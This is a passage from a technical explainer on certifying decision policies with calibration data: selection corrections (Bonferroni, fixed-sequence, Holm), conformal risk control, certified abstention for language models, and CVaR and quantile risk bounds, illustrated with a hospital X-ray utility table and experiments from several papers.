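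A hospital that kept the old entry would not find the mistake by calibrating. The held-out cases record each patient's condition but not the outcome of treatment, so the hospital would look up the utility in the same faulty table. If the network identified every condition perfectly, all patients with viral pneumonia, 6.4% of the database, would get antibiotics with a guaranteed utility of 10, but their real utility would be 3. The true failure rate would exceed the 5% allowed at α = 0.05, while the calibration data would show no failures. A weaker network would do less damage here because it would seldom single out pneumonia, and the hospital would order more tests.

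A table can also understate how bad the worst errors are. Wang and Dobriban tried a version in which the losses from severe mismatches, such as taking no action for a sick patient, are ten times as large. RAC's average loss rose sharply at larger values of α while its rate of critical errors stayed about the same, because its decisions do not depend on the changed entries. When more than one condition is possible, additional testing has the best worst case under both tables, and its entries are the same in both. With the same network and calibration data, RAC would therefore make the same decisions however large the penalty for leaving a sick patient untreated.

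Other entries in the utility table matter more under RAC than they would for a single patient. The value at risk of one patient's actions depends only on the order of the utilities, but RAC adds up floors across patients, so the differences between utilities matter too. Compare Patient 1 with a second patient who is almost certainly ill, with probabilities (0.04, 0.32, 0.32, 0.32). Patient 1's floor drops from 10 to 4 when the weight on coverage reaches 60, and the second patient's drops from 7 to 4 when it reaches 75. If testing a healthy person has utility 6 instead of 4, the floors drop at weights of 40 and 25. The second patient then gets full coverage first, even though testing a healthy person is still worth less than testing a sick one.

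Kiyani and colleagues leave robustness to a misspecified utility table for future work. They also suggest developing methods that need only preferences between actions, which doctors may find easier to state than numbers. In the meantime, a hospital that can give a range for each entry can run RAC with the lowest value in each range. If the true utilities are at least that high, every guarantee that holds under the cautious table also holds under the true one. For instance, entering 3 for antibiotics against pneumonia would have been safe for any mix of bacterial and viral cases.

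## Selecting one policy from many candidates on the calibration data

A hospital usually has several candidate policies. It can set the threshold for sending patients home anywhere from 57% to 90%, apply the max-min rule to several kinds of prediction sets, or run RAC at several failure rates. If it tries every candidate on the held-out cases and keeps the best one, a guarantee meant for a policy fixed in advance no longer holds. The hospital can still get a valid guarantee by correcting for the search, and the size of the correction depends largely on what it knows about the candidates before it looks at the data.

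### Why the best-looking candidate disappoints

A policy's failure count on the calibration cases depends partly on how good the policy is and partly on luck. Picking the policy with the lowest count favours lucky policies as well as good ones, and the luck does not carry over to new patients. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

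Suppose the hospital has 500 independent cases and wants a utility of at least 4 for 95% of patients, with α = δ = 0.05. Under the exact binomial test, a policy fixed beforehand passes if it fails in at most 16 cases. A policy whose true failure rate is just over 5% averages about 25 failures and has a 3.4% chance of passing. If the hospital tests 20 such policies and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.966²⁰, or about 50%.

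The simplest correction, known as the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of candidates. Each of the 20 policies must then pass at a level of 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which lowers the number of failures allowed from 16 to 11. An unsafe policy passes this test with probability at most 0.0025, so the chance that any unsafe policy among the 20 passes is at most 5%, however the policies' results depend on one another.

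The table shows how the problem and its correction grow with the number of candidates. The second column assumes independent policies that all fail for just over 5% of patients, and the last column assumes a good policy with a true failure rate of 2.5%.

| Candidates | Chance that an unsafe policy passes, no correction | Failures allowed after correction | Chance that the good policy passes after correction |
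|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16 | 87% |
| 5 | 16% | 13 | 63% |
| 20 | 50% | 11 | 40% |
| 100 | 97% | 10 | 29% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 7 | 7% |

Adding candidates lowers the allowance slowly but reduces a good policy's chance of passing more quickly. With 20 candidates, the hospital would need about 1,100 cases to bring the allowance back to 3.2% (16 failures in 500).

Real candidates are seldom independent. Thresholds of 57% and 58% treat nearly all patients alike, so they fail on nearly the same patients, and trying both adds little risk. Selection bias is still easy to find in practice. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* compares recipes for solving mathematics problems with a language model, such as different prompts and numbers of sampled answers. It repeatedly picks the recipe with the fewest errors on 150 problems and computes an ordinary 95% upper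 bound on its error rate. With 25 or 27 recipes to choose from, the bound was lower than the error rate on the remaining problems in about 22% of random splits. For recipes fixed in advance, this happened in 4% to 7% of splits on average.

The hospital can also avoid the correction by choosing a policy on half of the cases and certifying it on the other half. With 250 cases the allowance is six failures, and a policy with a true failure rate of 2.5% passes 57% of the time, compared with 40% under the Bonferroni correction for 20 candidates. However, 250 cases are a weaker basis for choosing the policy. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) adds that separate data removes the bias only when random noise causes it. If the hospital scores its policies on outcomes supplied by a biased model, the bias remains after the split.

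### When more caution can only help

Some searches need no correction. Suppose the policy sends a patient home when the network gives a probability of at least λ that the X-ray is normal, and orders testing otherwise. Raising λ moves patients from "home" to "testing". Because testing always yields at least 4, this can prevent outcomes below 4 but never cause them.

In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues give a rule for this situation. Let L_i(λ) be the loss on case i at setting λ, and let B be the largest possible loss. If no loss ever rises as λ rises, choose the lowest λ for which

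(L₁(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new exchangeable case is then at most α, provided that the most cautious setting never has a loss above α. If the hospital also knew the new patient's loss, it could choose the lowest λ at which the average loss over all n + 1 patients is at most α. That choice would treat all the patients alike, so the new patient's expected loss at that λ would be at most α. The actual rule assumes the largest possible loss for the new patient, so it never picks a lower λ than the fully informed choice, and raising λ never increases the loss.

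The rule controls an average, but the safety condition is about a quantile, because it says that 95% of patients should reach a utility of 4. To express the condition as an average, let the loss be 1 if the utility is below 4 and 0 otherwise. The average loss is then the failure rate, and keeping it at or below 5% is the same as keeping the value at risk at 4 or above. With B = 1 and n = 500, the rule picks the lowest threshold with at most 24 failures.

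This guarantee is marginal. For a high-confidence one, the hospital picks the lowest threshold with at most 16 failures, the same allowance as for a single policy, even if it searches thousands of thresholds. The reason is the same as for the search over floors: the search can end at an unsafe threshold only if the most cautious unsafe one passes, and the chance of this is at most 5%. (If there is no single most cautious unsafe threshold, the same argument works for thresholds arbitrarily close to the boundary.)

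The marginal rule is only slightly conservative. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent cases and losses without jumps at predictable settings, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), which is within 0.4 percentage points of the target here. They also tested the rule on images of gut polyps, where the loss is the share of polyp pixels that a model misses. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

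The method's guarantee no longer holds if the hospital raises its floor from 4 to 7. Testing a sick patient still yields at least 7, but testing a healthy one yields only 4, so a higher λ prevents some failures and causes others. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, without the one-way property, the expected loss under their rule can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. They suggest replacing each loss with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This works well when exceptions to the property are small. Here it would be useless, because the most cautious setting tests everyone, so every healthy patient would count as a failure at every λ.

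### Testing every candidate

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice as a problem of testing many hypotheses at once. Their method needs no one-way relation between caution and loss, and the candidates can differ in several settings or have nothing in common:

1. List the candidate policies before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each one, compute a p-value for the hypothesis that it is unsafe. If it failed in F of the n cases, this is P[Bin(n, α) ≤ F], the chance that a policy with a true failure rate of α would do at least as well.
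3. Certify a subset of the policies with a procedure whose chance of including even one unsafe policy is at most δ.
4. Deploy any certified policy.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the certified policies are safe at once. The hospital can therefore use the same 500 cases to pick the certified policy with the highest average utility, as long as the original list included every policy it might deploy.

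The Bonferroni correction is one choice for the third step, but it is usually too strict when neighbouring candidates behave alike, because it treats each one as a separate chance to pass by luck. Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ among the candidates. The hospital orders the candidates before seeing the data, tests them one at a time at the full level δ, and stops at the first that fails. An unsafe policy can be certified only if the first unsafe policy in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

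Suppose the hospital orders 20 thresholds from highest to lowest, and the first four fail to reach a utility of 4 in 6, 9, 14 and 19 cases. The Bonferroni correction allows 11 failures, so the hospital certifies the first two. Fixed-sequence testing allows 16, so the hospital certifies the first three and stops at the fourth. Starting from the lowest threshold would also be valid, but the first test would probably fail and the hospital would certify nothing.

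*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) recommends testing candidates in order from most to least promising. Such prior knowledge can help. In *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026), which certifies policies for when a language model should answer, the Bonferroni correction certified no policy in any of 300 trials. Two orders fixed using other problems certified a policy in 23 and 22 of the trials respectively, which is still under 8%. No order certified a policy when the target error rate was 0.5%.

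The most cautious candidate is not always the most promising. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) studies systems that suppress unimportant alarms in intensive care. At the smallest threshold, 15 of 18 runs suppressed no alarms. With no suppressed alarms, the upper bound on the share of wrong suppressions is 100%, so testing that starts at this threshold stops at the first step. An earlier version of the work, which used this order, certified none of 45 combinations.

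A compromise is to start at several places in the order and divide δ among the starting points instead of among all the candidates. With four starting points, each of the hospital's tests would use a level of 0.0125 and allow 14 failures. *Learn then Test* includes this variant, and *I-CALM* (2026) uses it with exact binomial bounds to choose when a language model should abstain. *When to Forget* (2026) uses an ordinary fixed sequence to choose when an AI agent may edit its working context. The policies in the sequence need not become steadily riskier. If the first policy does not pass, the agent does not edit its context.

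The methods so far set the floor in advance and look for a policy that meets it. *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) instead looks for the policy with the highest certified floor. In its simplest version, the rank rule gives each policy a floor, with δ divided by the number of policies. For 20 policies and 500 cases, each policy's floor is its 12th-lowest utility instead of its 17th-lowest, and the hospital can deploy whichever policy has the highest floor.

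Their improved version uses one sample to propose a floor for each policy and a fresh sample to test the proposals. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with δ/K, the second with δ/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. This is Holm's procedure, and it certifies every policy that the Bonferroni correction would, and sometimes more. It is valid because all the policies certified before it reaches the first unsafe one are safe, so δ only has to be divided among the policies that remain.

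Shihab and colleagues tested 24 configurations of language models, using 4,000 prompts for the proposals and 2,500 for the tests. A jury of five models scored the replies from 0 to 100, and the aim was to certify, with 95% confidence, a floor that 90% of replies would meet. The improved version's floor averaged 1.5 points higher than the floor from either of the simpler corrections, and the selected policy met its floor in 96.4% of 500 trials. The jury's scores serve as the utility table, so the certificate covers harm to people only to the extent that the scores reflect it.

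### When a model should answer and when it should abstain

A language model that may decline to answer is a good test of these methods. A verifier scores each answer, and the system returns the answer if the score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. The operator wants the error rate among returned answers to be at most α. Raising the threshold can increase this error rate if it removes mostly right answers, so conformal risk control does not apply directly.

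Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, studied this case with few labelled problems, as happens when an expert must label each one. He used seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters to solve problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. Each model had between 67 and 158 calibration problems. The verifiers scored solutions by signals such as the model's confidence in its own words or the output of a simple classifier applied to its internal states.

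The standard method sorts the calibration answers by score and considers up to 20 sizes for the set of returned answers. For each size, it computes the exact binomial upper bound on the error rate at confidence level 1 − δ/20, where δ = 0.1. It then picks the largest set whose bound is at most α. When α was the model's overall error rate, the method returned 21% of answers on average, which is poor because returning every answer would roughly meet that target.

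The exact binomial bound did not cause the drop in the answered share. In the same procedure, a bound that combines two general inequalities, Hoeffding's and Bentkus's, reduced the share to 16%, and one based on betting reduced it to 9%. Balaji notes that, for a fixed set size, no other non-randomised test at the same error level is more likely to certify a set that meets the requirement.

Most of the loss comes from dividing δ. If all m answers in a set are correct, the method can certify an error rate of α only when (1 − α)^m is at most the level of the test. For α = 0.1, a level of 0.1 requires 22 answers without an error, but a level of 0.1/20 requires 51, which is most of the calibration set for some of these models. For α = 0.05 at the same level, the method requires 104, and four of the seven models had fewer than that in total. If the set instead has an error rate of half the target,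 certifying α = 0.1 takes about 195 returned answers.

Balaji then tried testing the sizes in order, each at the full level of 0.1, starting from the first size that passes. The average answered share rose from 21% to 43%. However, this procedure has no proof of validity, because its starting point depends on the data. It can start at any size, so it has many chances to start at one that passes by luck, each at the full level. In eight simulated settings, it returned an unsafe threshold in 3% to 8% of draws, within the allowed 10%, but there is no guarantee that it would stay within that limit in other settings.

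Starting at the strictest threshold is valid, but it fails for a different reason. The smallest set in this study leaves nine answers to test. Even if all nine are correct, the upper bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.1^(1/9), or about 23%. The first test therefore cannot pass for any target below 23%, however good the verifier is, and the procedure stops there. For five of the seven models, even the overall error rate was below 23%.

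The repair is to fix the starting point in advance, at a set of answers large enough to pass. Balaji uses the training data to choose candidate thresholds that return about 2%, 4%, 6% and so on of all answers. The walk starts at the first threshold expected to return c times the smallest number of answers that can pass with no errors. It then moves to lower thresholds, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first that does not pass. With 154 calibration problems, a target of 12% and c = 2, the smallest number is 19 answers, so the walk starts at the threshold that returns about 26% of answers, or 40 problems. The first test can then be passed with one error.

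Starting at the minimum (c = 1) works badly because a single error ends the walk. At the easiest target, the answered share was 13%, lower than with the standard method. Balaji therefore simulates the whole procedure before calibration, using the verifier's performance on training data, and keeps the c that returns the most answers. If the simulation is inaccurate, the walk may return fewer answers, but the guarantee still holds. The table gives averages over 21 pairs of model and verifier.

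| Target error rate, as a share of the model's own | Answered share, standard | Answered share, repaired | Certificates issued, standard | Certificates issued, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21% | 39% | 33% | 50% |
| 75% | 5% | 16% | 10% | 28% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 3% | 1% | 7% |

So at the easiest target, the repaired method recovers most of the unproved walk's gain. At the 75% target, using five sizes instead of 20 in the standard method raised the answered share only from 5% to 7%. Testing only the repaired method's first threshold gave 10%, and continuing the walk gave 16%. But the repaired method still usually certifies nothing at the targets that would make a verifier useful.

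How often a method issues certificates also affects how far an operator can trust them. The guarantee limits unsafe certificates to a share δ of all calibration sets, including those that yield no certificate. If a method issues certificates for a share P of these sets, up to δ/P of the certificates can be wrong. In one simulated setting, the standard method certified a threshold in only 0.4% of draws, and 69% of those certificates were wrong, although its overall failure rate was far below 10%. When a certificate was wrong, the true error rate was typically only 4% to 12% above the target in relative terms. In the simulations where the repaired method issued certificates at least 40% of the time, 6% to 11% of those certificates were wrong.

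More labels help if the verifier is good. Balaji simulated a model with a 16% error rate and a 12% target, and measured the verifier by the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. When this probability is 0.76, the repaired method issues a certificate in most draws once it has about 200 labeled problems, and returns half of all answers once it has about 500. At 0.66, it returns fewer than half even with 3,000. An operator with a weak verifier would gain more from improving it than from collecting more labels.

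These are counts of separate problems. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* had an average of 4.74 answers per problem, with a correlation of 0.45 between errors on the same problem. By the usual formula for clustered samples, that many answers provide less information than two independent ones. Balaji therefore uses one answer per problem.

A policy can also reach a low error rate by answering almost nothing. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, therefore jointly bound the error among returned answers, the share of cases answered, and the average utility after subtracting a penalty for each abstention. They train the model on one part of the data, fix a grid of thresholds on another, and use a third part once for certification. The bounds hold for the whole grid at once, so the operator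 can choose the pair of thresholds with the highest certified utility.

Certifying a system that answers rarely is hard because few cases contribute to its error rate. If the share of cases the system must answer falls from 40% to 10%, the safety margin of a standard construction based on Hoeffding's inequality quadruples, while that of Yu and Liu's construction roughly doubles. On one image-labelling task, their method certified an answered share 22 percentage points higher than a Hoeffding-based method did, but on another it did worse.

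### How much data a search needs

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* proves that searching over many recipes unavoidably loosens the certificate. Suppose M independent recipes are each wrong half the time. On n cases, the lowest observed error rate will often fall below one half by an amount proportional to √(ln M / n). Any certificate that stays valid for whichever recipe looks best must allow for this gap. Fixed-sequence testing is consistent with this result because it doesn't allow certifying whichever recipe looks best.

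The paper also works out how many cases bring its certificate within twice the true error rate. With δ = 0.05 and four recipes, it takes 4,076 cases if the true rate is 2%, and 571 if it is 10%. Having 24 recipes instead of four adds only 7% to 11%. If p is the true rate and the observed rate matches it, the approximate formula is

n ≈ 3.26 × (ln M + 2.5 ln n + ln(2/δ)) / p.

Safer systems need more cases because their errors are rarer. The number of recipes, M, matters little here because the term 2.5 ln n is much larger than ln M. At a 2% error rate, 2.5 ln n is about 21, while ln M is 1.4 for four recipes and 3.2 for 24. Most of the larger term is needed because the operator may watch the results as they come in and stop at any time.

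A hospital that fixes its sample size in advance doesn't need to correct for stopping early. If the true failure rate is 2% and the observed rate matches it, the exact binomial test with δ divided by four certifies a failure rate of at most 4% from about 500 cases. With 24 candidates, it needs about 750 cases, or 50% more. The number of candidates matters much more here than it does with the correction for early stopping, but the total is still far below 4,076.

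### Decisions returned by an optimiser

Engineering problems often have infinitely many candidates. A designer may want the cheapest pipe network that keeps the water pressure above a minimum, but checking the pressure in each design requires a slow simulation. The designer therefore trains a fast model to predict the pressure, adds a safety margin from conformal prediction, and uses an optimiser to find the cheapest design predicted to meet the minimum with that margin.

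*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* shows that the margin may give almost no protection. In its tests on two simulated chemical plants, a margin that covered the model's error for about 90% of random inputs covered it for as few as 17% of the returned decisions. In a further comparison that added a water network, 37% to 51% of the returned decisions broke the true constraint without a margin, and 35% to 49% did with it. The optimiser searches for cheap designs that the model predicts will meet the constraint, and a design is often cheap because the model's prediction for it is too optimistic.

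The margin's coverage of random inputs does not limit the share of optimised decisions that are unsafe. For example, let a decision be a point (u, v) in the unit square, and let the true constraint be u + v ≤ 1. The model leaves out u and requires only v ≤ 1, so its error on random points is uniform between 0 and 1. A margin of 0.9 covers 90% of these errors and tightens the model's constraint to v ≤ 0.1. If the objective rewards high u and high v, the optimiser returns (1, 0.1), which breaks the true constraint. If it rewards low u and high v, the optimiser returns (0, 0.1), which is safe. The share of unsafe decisions can therefore be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how often each objective occurs.

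The remedy is to calibrate on the decisions the optimiser returns. Each calibration case is then an optimisation problem and the decision returned for it, which the designer checks in the simulator. A hospital already calibrates this way, because it records the utility of the action the policy chose for each patient rather than the network's average error.

The paper applies this to 40 candidate margins, testing each on 300 problems, and aims for at most 12% of decisions to break the constraint. Dividing δ = 0.05 by 40 lowers the number of violations allowed from 26 to 19. The verdicts held on fresh problems for all 30 margins that were checked. The 22 certified margins had violation rates of at most 5%, and the eight rejected ones had rates between 13% and 20%. At one cost level, the procedure took 1,500 simulator runs to choose the margin and 300 to certify it. Changing the solver or its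 number of starting points may change the decisions, so the designer would have to repeat the certification.

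## Limiting how bad the worst outcomes are

A certified floor limits how many patients fall below it, but not how far they fall. Take the population from the discussion of sample sizes, where the hospital's policy gives a utility of 10 to 78% of patients, 8 to 12%, 7 to 6%, 4 to 2%, 1 to 1% and 0 to 1%. At α = 0.05 the floor is 7, and 4% of patients fall below it. Suppose the patients with a utility of 0 all have COVID-19 and went home untreated, and the hospital decides to score this mistake as −190 instead. The floor is still 7, and 4% of patients still fall below it. But average utility drops from 9.3 to 7.4, and the average among the worst-off 5% drops from 3.2 to −34.8.

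To limit the size of failures, a hospital can control the average loss, the average loss over the worst cases, or the whole distribution of losses. All of these require more data than a floor does, and guarantees about averages also require a known upper limit on the loss. In this section, the loss is 10 − u(a, y), so losses in the X-ray table range from 0 for the best outcome to 10 for the worst.

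### Counting the conditions outside the set

For people who care about expected loss, Wang and Dobriban replace the max-min rule with one that also takes into account the conditions outside the prediction set. Let ℓ_in be an action's largest loss over the conditions in the set, and ℓ_out its largest loss over the conditions outside it. Suppose the hospital knows only that the set contains the true condition with probability at least 1 − α.

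If the probability of a condition outside the set is q, the expected loss is at most (1 − q)ℓ_in + qℓ_out. This expression is linear in q, so it is highest at one end of the range from 0 to α. If ℓ_out is larger than ℓ_in, the worst case is q = α, and otherwise it is q = 0. The worst-case expected loss is therefore

ℓ_in + α(ℓ_out − ℓ_in)₊,

where (z)₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. An adversary can reach this value by putting probability 1 − α on the worst condition inside the set and α on the worst one outside, so the formula can't be improved without more information.

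For the set {Normal} and α = 0.05, the scores are:

| Action | ℓ_in | ℓ_out | Score | Score if untreated COVID-19 costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Antibiotics | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Quarantine | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Additional testing | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

With the original table, the hospital sends the patient home, as it does under max-min. If the loss from leaving COVID-19 untreated is 200, the hospital orders testing instead. The decision changes when this loss exceeds 6/α, which is 120 for α = 0.05 and 600 for α = 0.01.

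The formula is very cautious because it assumes the entire 5% could be COVID-19. If a patient is given a 99.9% probability of a normal X-ray, and that probability is right, sending them home has an expected loss of at most 0.2. But if the set is {Normal}, the score is still 10, and the hospital orders a test. The rule uses only the set and α, so it cannot distinguish this patient from one with the same set and a 90% probability.

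### Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction

Wang and Dobriban also fit the sets to this aim, with an algorithm they call Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction (ROCP). Like RAC, it uses a single price for coverage, but it scores the options differently. If an action keeps the loss at or below Q with probability t, and its largest loss in the table is M, its score at coverage t is

tQ + (1 − t)M.

Patient 2 from the discussion of RAC has probabilities of 0.50 for normal, 0.05 for pneumonia, 0.40 for COVID-19 and 0.05 for lung opacity. At 50% coverage, going home scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. Testing keeps the loss to at most 3 if the patient has any of the three illnesses, so it scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.5. ROCP therefore never sends this patient home, whatever the price of coverage. RAC sent the patient home at α = 0.30 because it ignores how large the loss is when its bound fails.

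ROCP chooses its tuning parameter on the calibration cases with the same search as RAC, so its sets contain the true condition with marginal probability at least 1 − α for any network. It then picks the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss for the final set.

On the X-ray data with the original table, this last step makes no difference, because the formula picks the same action as max-min for every non-empty set and every α below 0.5. This explains why the two rules did almost equally well on generic conformal sets. The rules differ under the harsher table described earlier, in which leaving pneumonia or COVID-19 untreated incurs a loss of 100. Wang and Dobriban report that ROCP then almost eliminated critical mistakes and nearly matched the average loss of best response.

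This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the hospital can get it without using the X-rays. With the harsher table, sending a patient home scores 100α for the set {Normal}, and testing scores 6. Once α is above 0.06, the formula picks testing for every non-empty set, so the hospital tests everyone. That eliminates critical mistakes and, with the database's mix of conditions, gives an average loss of 3.4 whichever network is used. At α = 0.05, the rule still sends home patients with the set {Normal}, but it tests everyone else, including those with the set {COVID-19}.

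The second experiment is a simplified driving task built from BDD100K, a public collection of driving images. An object detector gives probabilities for eight hazard states, defined by whether something is close ahead, to the left or to the right. No other method had a lower average loss than ROCP at any α, and ROCP chose actions that lead to a collision less often than RAC did. RAC's average loss began to rise once α passed about 0.03.

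The proof that the rule is optimal assumes conditional coverage, meaning that each patient's set contains the true condition with probability at least 1 − α. The calibration data guarantee this coverage only on average over patients. Wang and Dobriban acknowledge the difference and rely on experiments to show that the rule still helps.

The difference can matter when failures are concentrated in one group. Suppose half of all patients are like Patient 1, who is healthy with probability 0.90, and get the set {Normal}. The other half are like Patient 2 and get all four conditions. Average coverage is 95%. With the harsher table and α = 0.05, the formula gives Patient 1 a score of 5 for going home and 6 for testing, so Patient 1 goes home. Patient 1's true expected loss is 9.9 for going home and 5.6 for testing. Averaged over both groups, the score is 5.5 but the true loss is 6.9, so the score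 is not a valid bound on the average loss. The sets in this example are the ones RAC builds for the original table. ROCP would build different sets and test Patient 1, but only if the network's probabilities are roughly right.

### The average over the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst cases, here the worst 5%. In the population above, these are 1% with a loss of 10, 1% with 9, 2% with 6 and 1% with 3, so the CVaR is 6.8. If untreated COVID-19 has a loss of 200 instead of 10, the CVaR is 44.8.

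CVaR can also be written as a minimum:

CVaR = min over t of { t + E[(L − t)₊] / α }.

Here L is the loss and t is a reserve, like money set aside in advance. Any loss beyond the reserve is multiplied by 1/α. The best reserve is the value at risk of the loss, which is 3 in the example. The average excess over 3 is 0.01 × 7 + 0.01 × 6 + 0.02 × 3 = 0.19, so the formula again gives 3 + 0.19/0.05 = 6.8.

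The formula makes CVaR easier to certify because the hospital doesn't need to know the best reserve. Any other reserve gives a result at least as high, so the hospital can fix a reserve, put an upper bound on the average excess, and get a valid upper bound on CVaR.

*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) also uses the reserve to build the policy. For a given t, the policy picks the action with the lowest expected excess over t under the model's probabilities. In the X-ray table, t sets how cautious the hospital is. Suppose the three illnesses have the same odds relative to each other as they did for the patient in the first section. Then t = 0 gives the usual rule of sending patients home when the probability of a normal X-ray is at least 57%. With t = 3 the threshold is 69%, and with t = 6 the hospital tests everyone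 who might be ill.

The calibration works as follows:

1. Fix a list of K candidate reserves before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each reserve t, find the action that its policy picks for each calibration case, and compute the penalty (L_i − t)₊/α from the true outcome.
3. Compute the upper bound t + average penalty + B√(ln(K/δ)/(2n)), where B is the largest possible penalty.
4. Use the reserve with the lowest bound, and certify its policy if the bound is at or below the target.

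The last term in the bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality with a Bonferroni correction, so the hospital can choose freely among the K reserves.

Farzaneh and Simeone tested the method on a base station with eight antennas that must choose a radio beam without knowing the exact channel to the user. The loss, from 0 to 1, is the share of the possible data rate that the chosen beam loses. In a simplified setting, the estimate of the user's direction is off by 3 degrees to one side or the other, and α is 0.3. While both sides have probabilities below 0.7, the policy based on value at risk aims near the middle. When one side reaches 0.7, the policy switches abruptly to that side, because the other side's probability is then within the 0.3 allowed for failures. The policy based on CVaR shifts gradually toward the likelier side.

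The main experiment simulates radio waves in Munich, and the model's description of how materials affect the waves contains errors. The target was a CVaR of at most 0.25 at α = 0.2, with 95% confidence, using 12,000 calibration cases and 30 reserves. Losses of up to 1 give penalties of up to 1/0.2 = 5, so the margin is

5 × √(ln(30/0.05)/24,000) ≈ 0.08.

In 500 trials, a policy based on value at risk missed the conditional value at risk (CVaR) target 53.4% of the time, while the CVaR-based policy never missed it. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the first policy was not designed to meet that target. Each trial drew new test data but used the same calibration set, so the trials do not test whether the certificate holds for 95% of calibration sets.

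Even with 12,000 cases, the margin of 0.08 is almost a third of the target. The largest penalty is proportional to 1/α, so at α = 0.05 the margin would be 0.33, which is more than the target. Reducing it to 0.08 would take 16 times as many cases. For our hospital, with 500 cases, a single reserve of 3 and losses up to 10, the largest penalty is 140 and the margin is 7.7. If the calibration cases match the population, the upper bound on CVaR is 14.5, which is higher than the largest possible loss.

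Other inequalities depend less strongly on α. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) restates a bound that Brown proved in 2007, whose margin is the range of losses times √(5 ln(3/δ)/(αn)). For δ = 0.05 and a single policy, this margin is smaller than the Hoeffding margin when α is below about 7%. However, the bound requires a continuous loss distribution, which the X-ray table doesn't have.

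### One band for the whole distribution

A hospital that doesn't want to commit to one measure can use quantile risk control (Snell et al., 2022), which bounds the entire loss distribution at once. The method sorts the calibration losses from lowest to highest and computes a number b_i for each i. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every i at the same time, the share of all patients whose loss is no larger than the i-th lowest calibration loss is at least b_i. As with the rank rule, the true shares behave like sorted uniform random numbers, so the b_i don't depend on the loss distribution.

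The worst distribution that fits these limits gives a share b₁ of patients the lowest calibration loss, b₂ − b₁ the second lowest, and so on. The remaining share, 1 − b_n, gets the largest possible loss, which the hospital must know. If the limits hold, every quantile of this distribution is at least as high as the corresponding true quantile. Its mean, value at risk and CVaR are therefore all upper bounds on the true values, and the hospital can decide which to report after seeing the data.

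This flexibility makes the bounds looser. In one experiment, Snell and colleagues used 1,000 random trials to choose thresholds for a network that labels objects in photographs, with 95% confidence. The average results were:

| Measure | Actual loss | Bound from the full band | Bound from the best method for that measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.048 | 0.088 | 0.055 |
| Value at risk | 0.134 | 0.179 | 0.166 |
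| CVaR | 0.208 | 0.453 | 0.419 |

The best bound on CVaR, a tail average, comes from a band that uses only the higher losses, but it is still twice the actual value. Tail averages are hard to bound because they depend on the few largest losses and on how much probability may lie beyond them.

### How new cases fall between the old ones

In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) aim for tighter bounds by predicting the losses of a batch of m new patients. The n calibration losses divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins, and the method counts how many of the new patients' losses fall into each.

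Suppose there are two calibration cases and two new ones, with no ties. If we sort all four losses, the calibration cases can occupy any two of the four positions. There are six possibilities, and exchangeability makes them equally likely. Each one corresponds to one set of bin counts:

(2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0), (0, 0, 2), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1).

Both new patients land in the top bin with probability 1/6, compared with 1/9 if they fell independently into three equally likely bins. The bins have unknown and unequal sizes, so new patients tend to land together. In general, there are (m + n)!/(m! n!) possible sets of counts, all equally likely, whatever the loss distribution.

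To get a bound, the method draws many random sets of counts. For each set, it rounds every new loss up to the top of its bin, using the largest possible loss for the top bin, and computes the CVaR of the batch. The bound is the 1 − δ quantile of these CVaRs.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on finding polyps in medical images, labelling photographs and recognising emotions in online comments. The loss was the share of true pixels or labels that the model missed. They set each model's threshold so that the average loss over the worst 20% of cases would be at most 0.4 with 90% confidence. They used 200 calibration cases and 500 test cases, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

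| Method | Target met, polyps | Target met, photographs | Target met, comments | Labels returned per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band on the higher losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6.8 |
| Bin counts | 93.5% | 95.9% | 92.5% | 3.3 |
| Normal approximation | 84.4% | 84.1% | 84.4% | not reported |

The band leaves most of its allowance unused and returns twice as many labels as the method based on bin counts. The normal approximation, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025, is valid only as the calibration set grows without limit. With 200 calibration cases, it met the target about 84% of the time instead of the required 90%.

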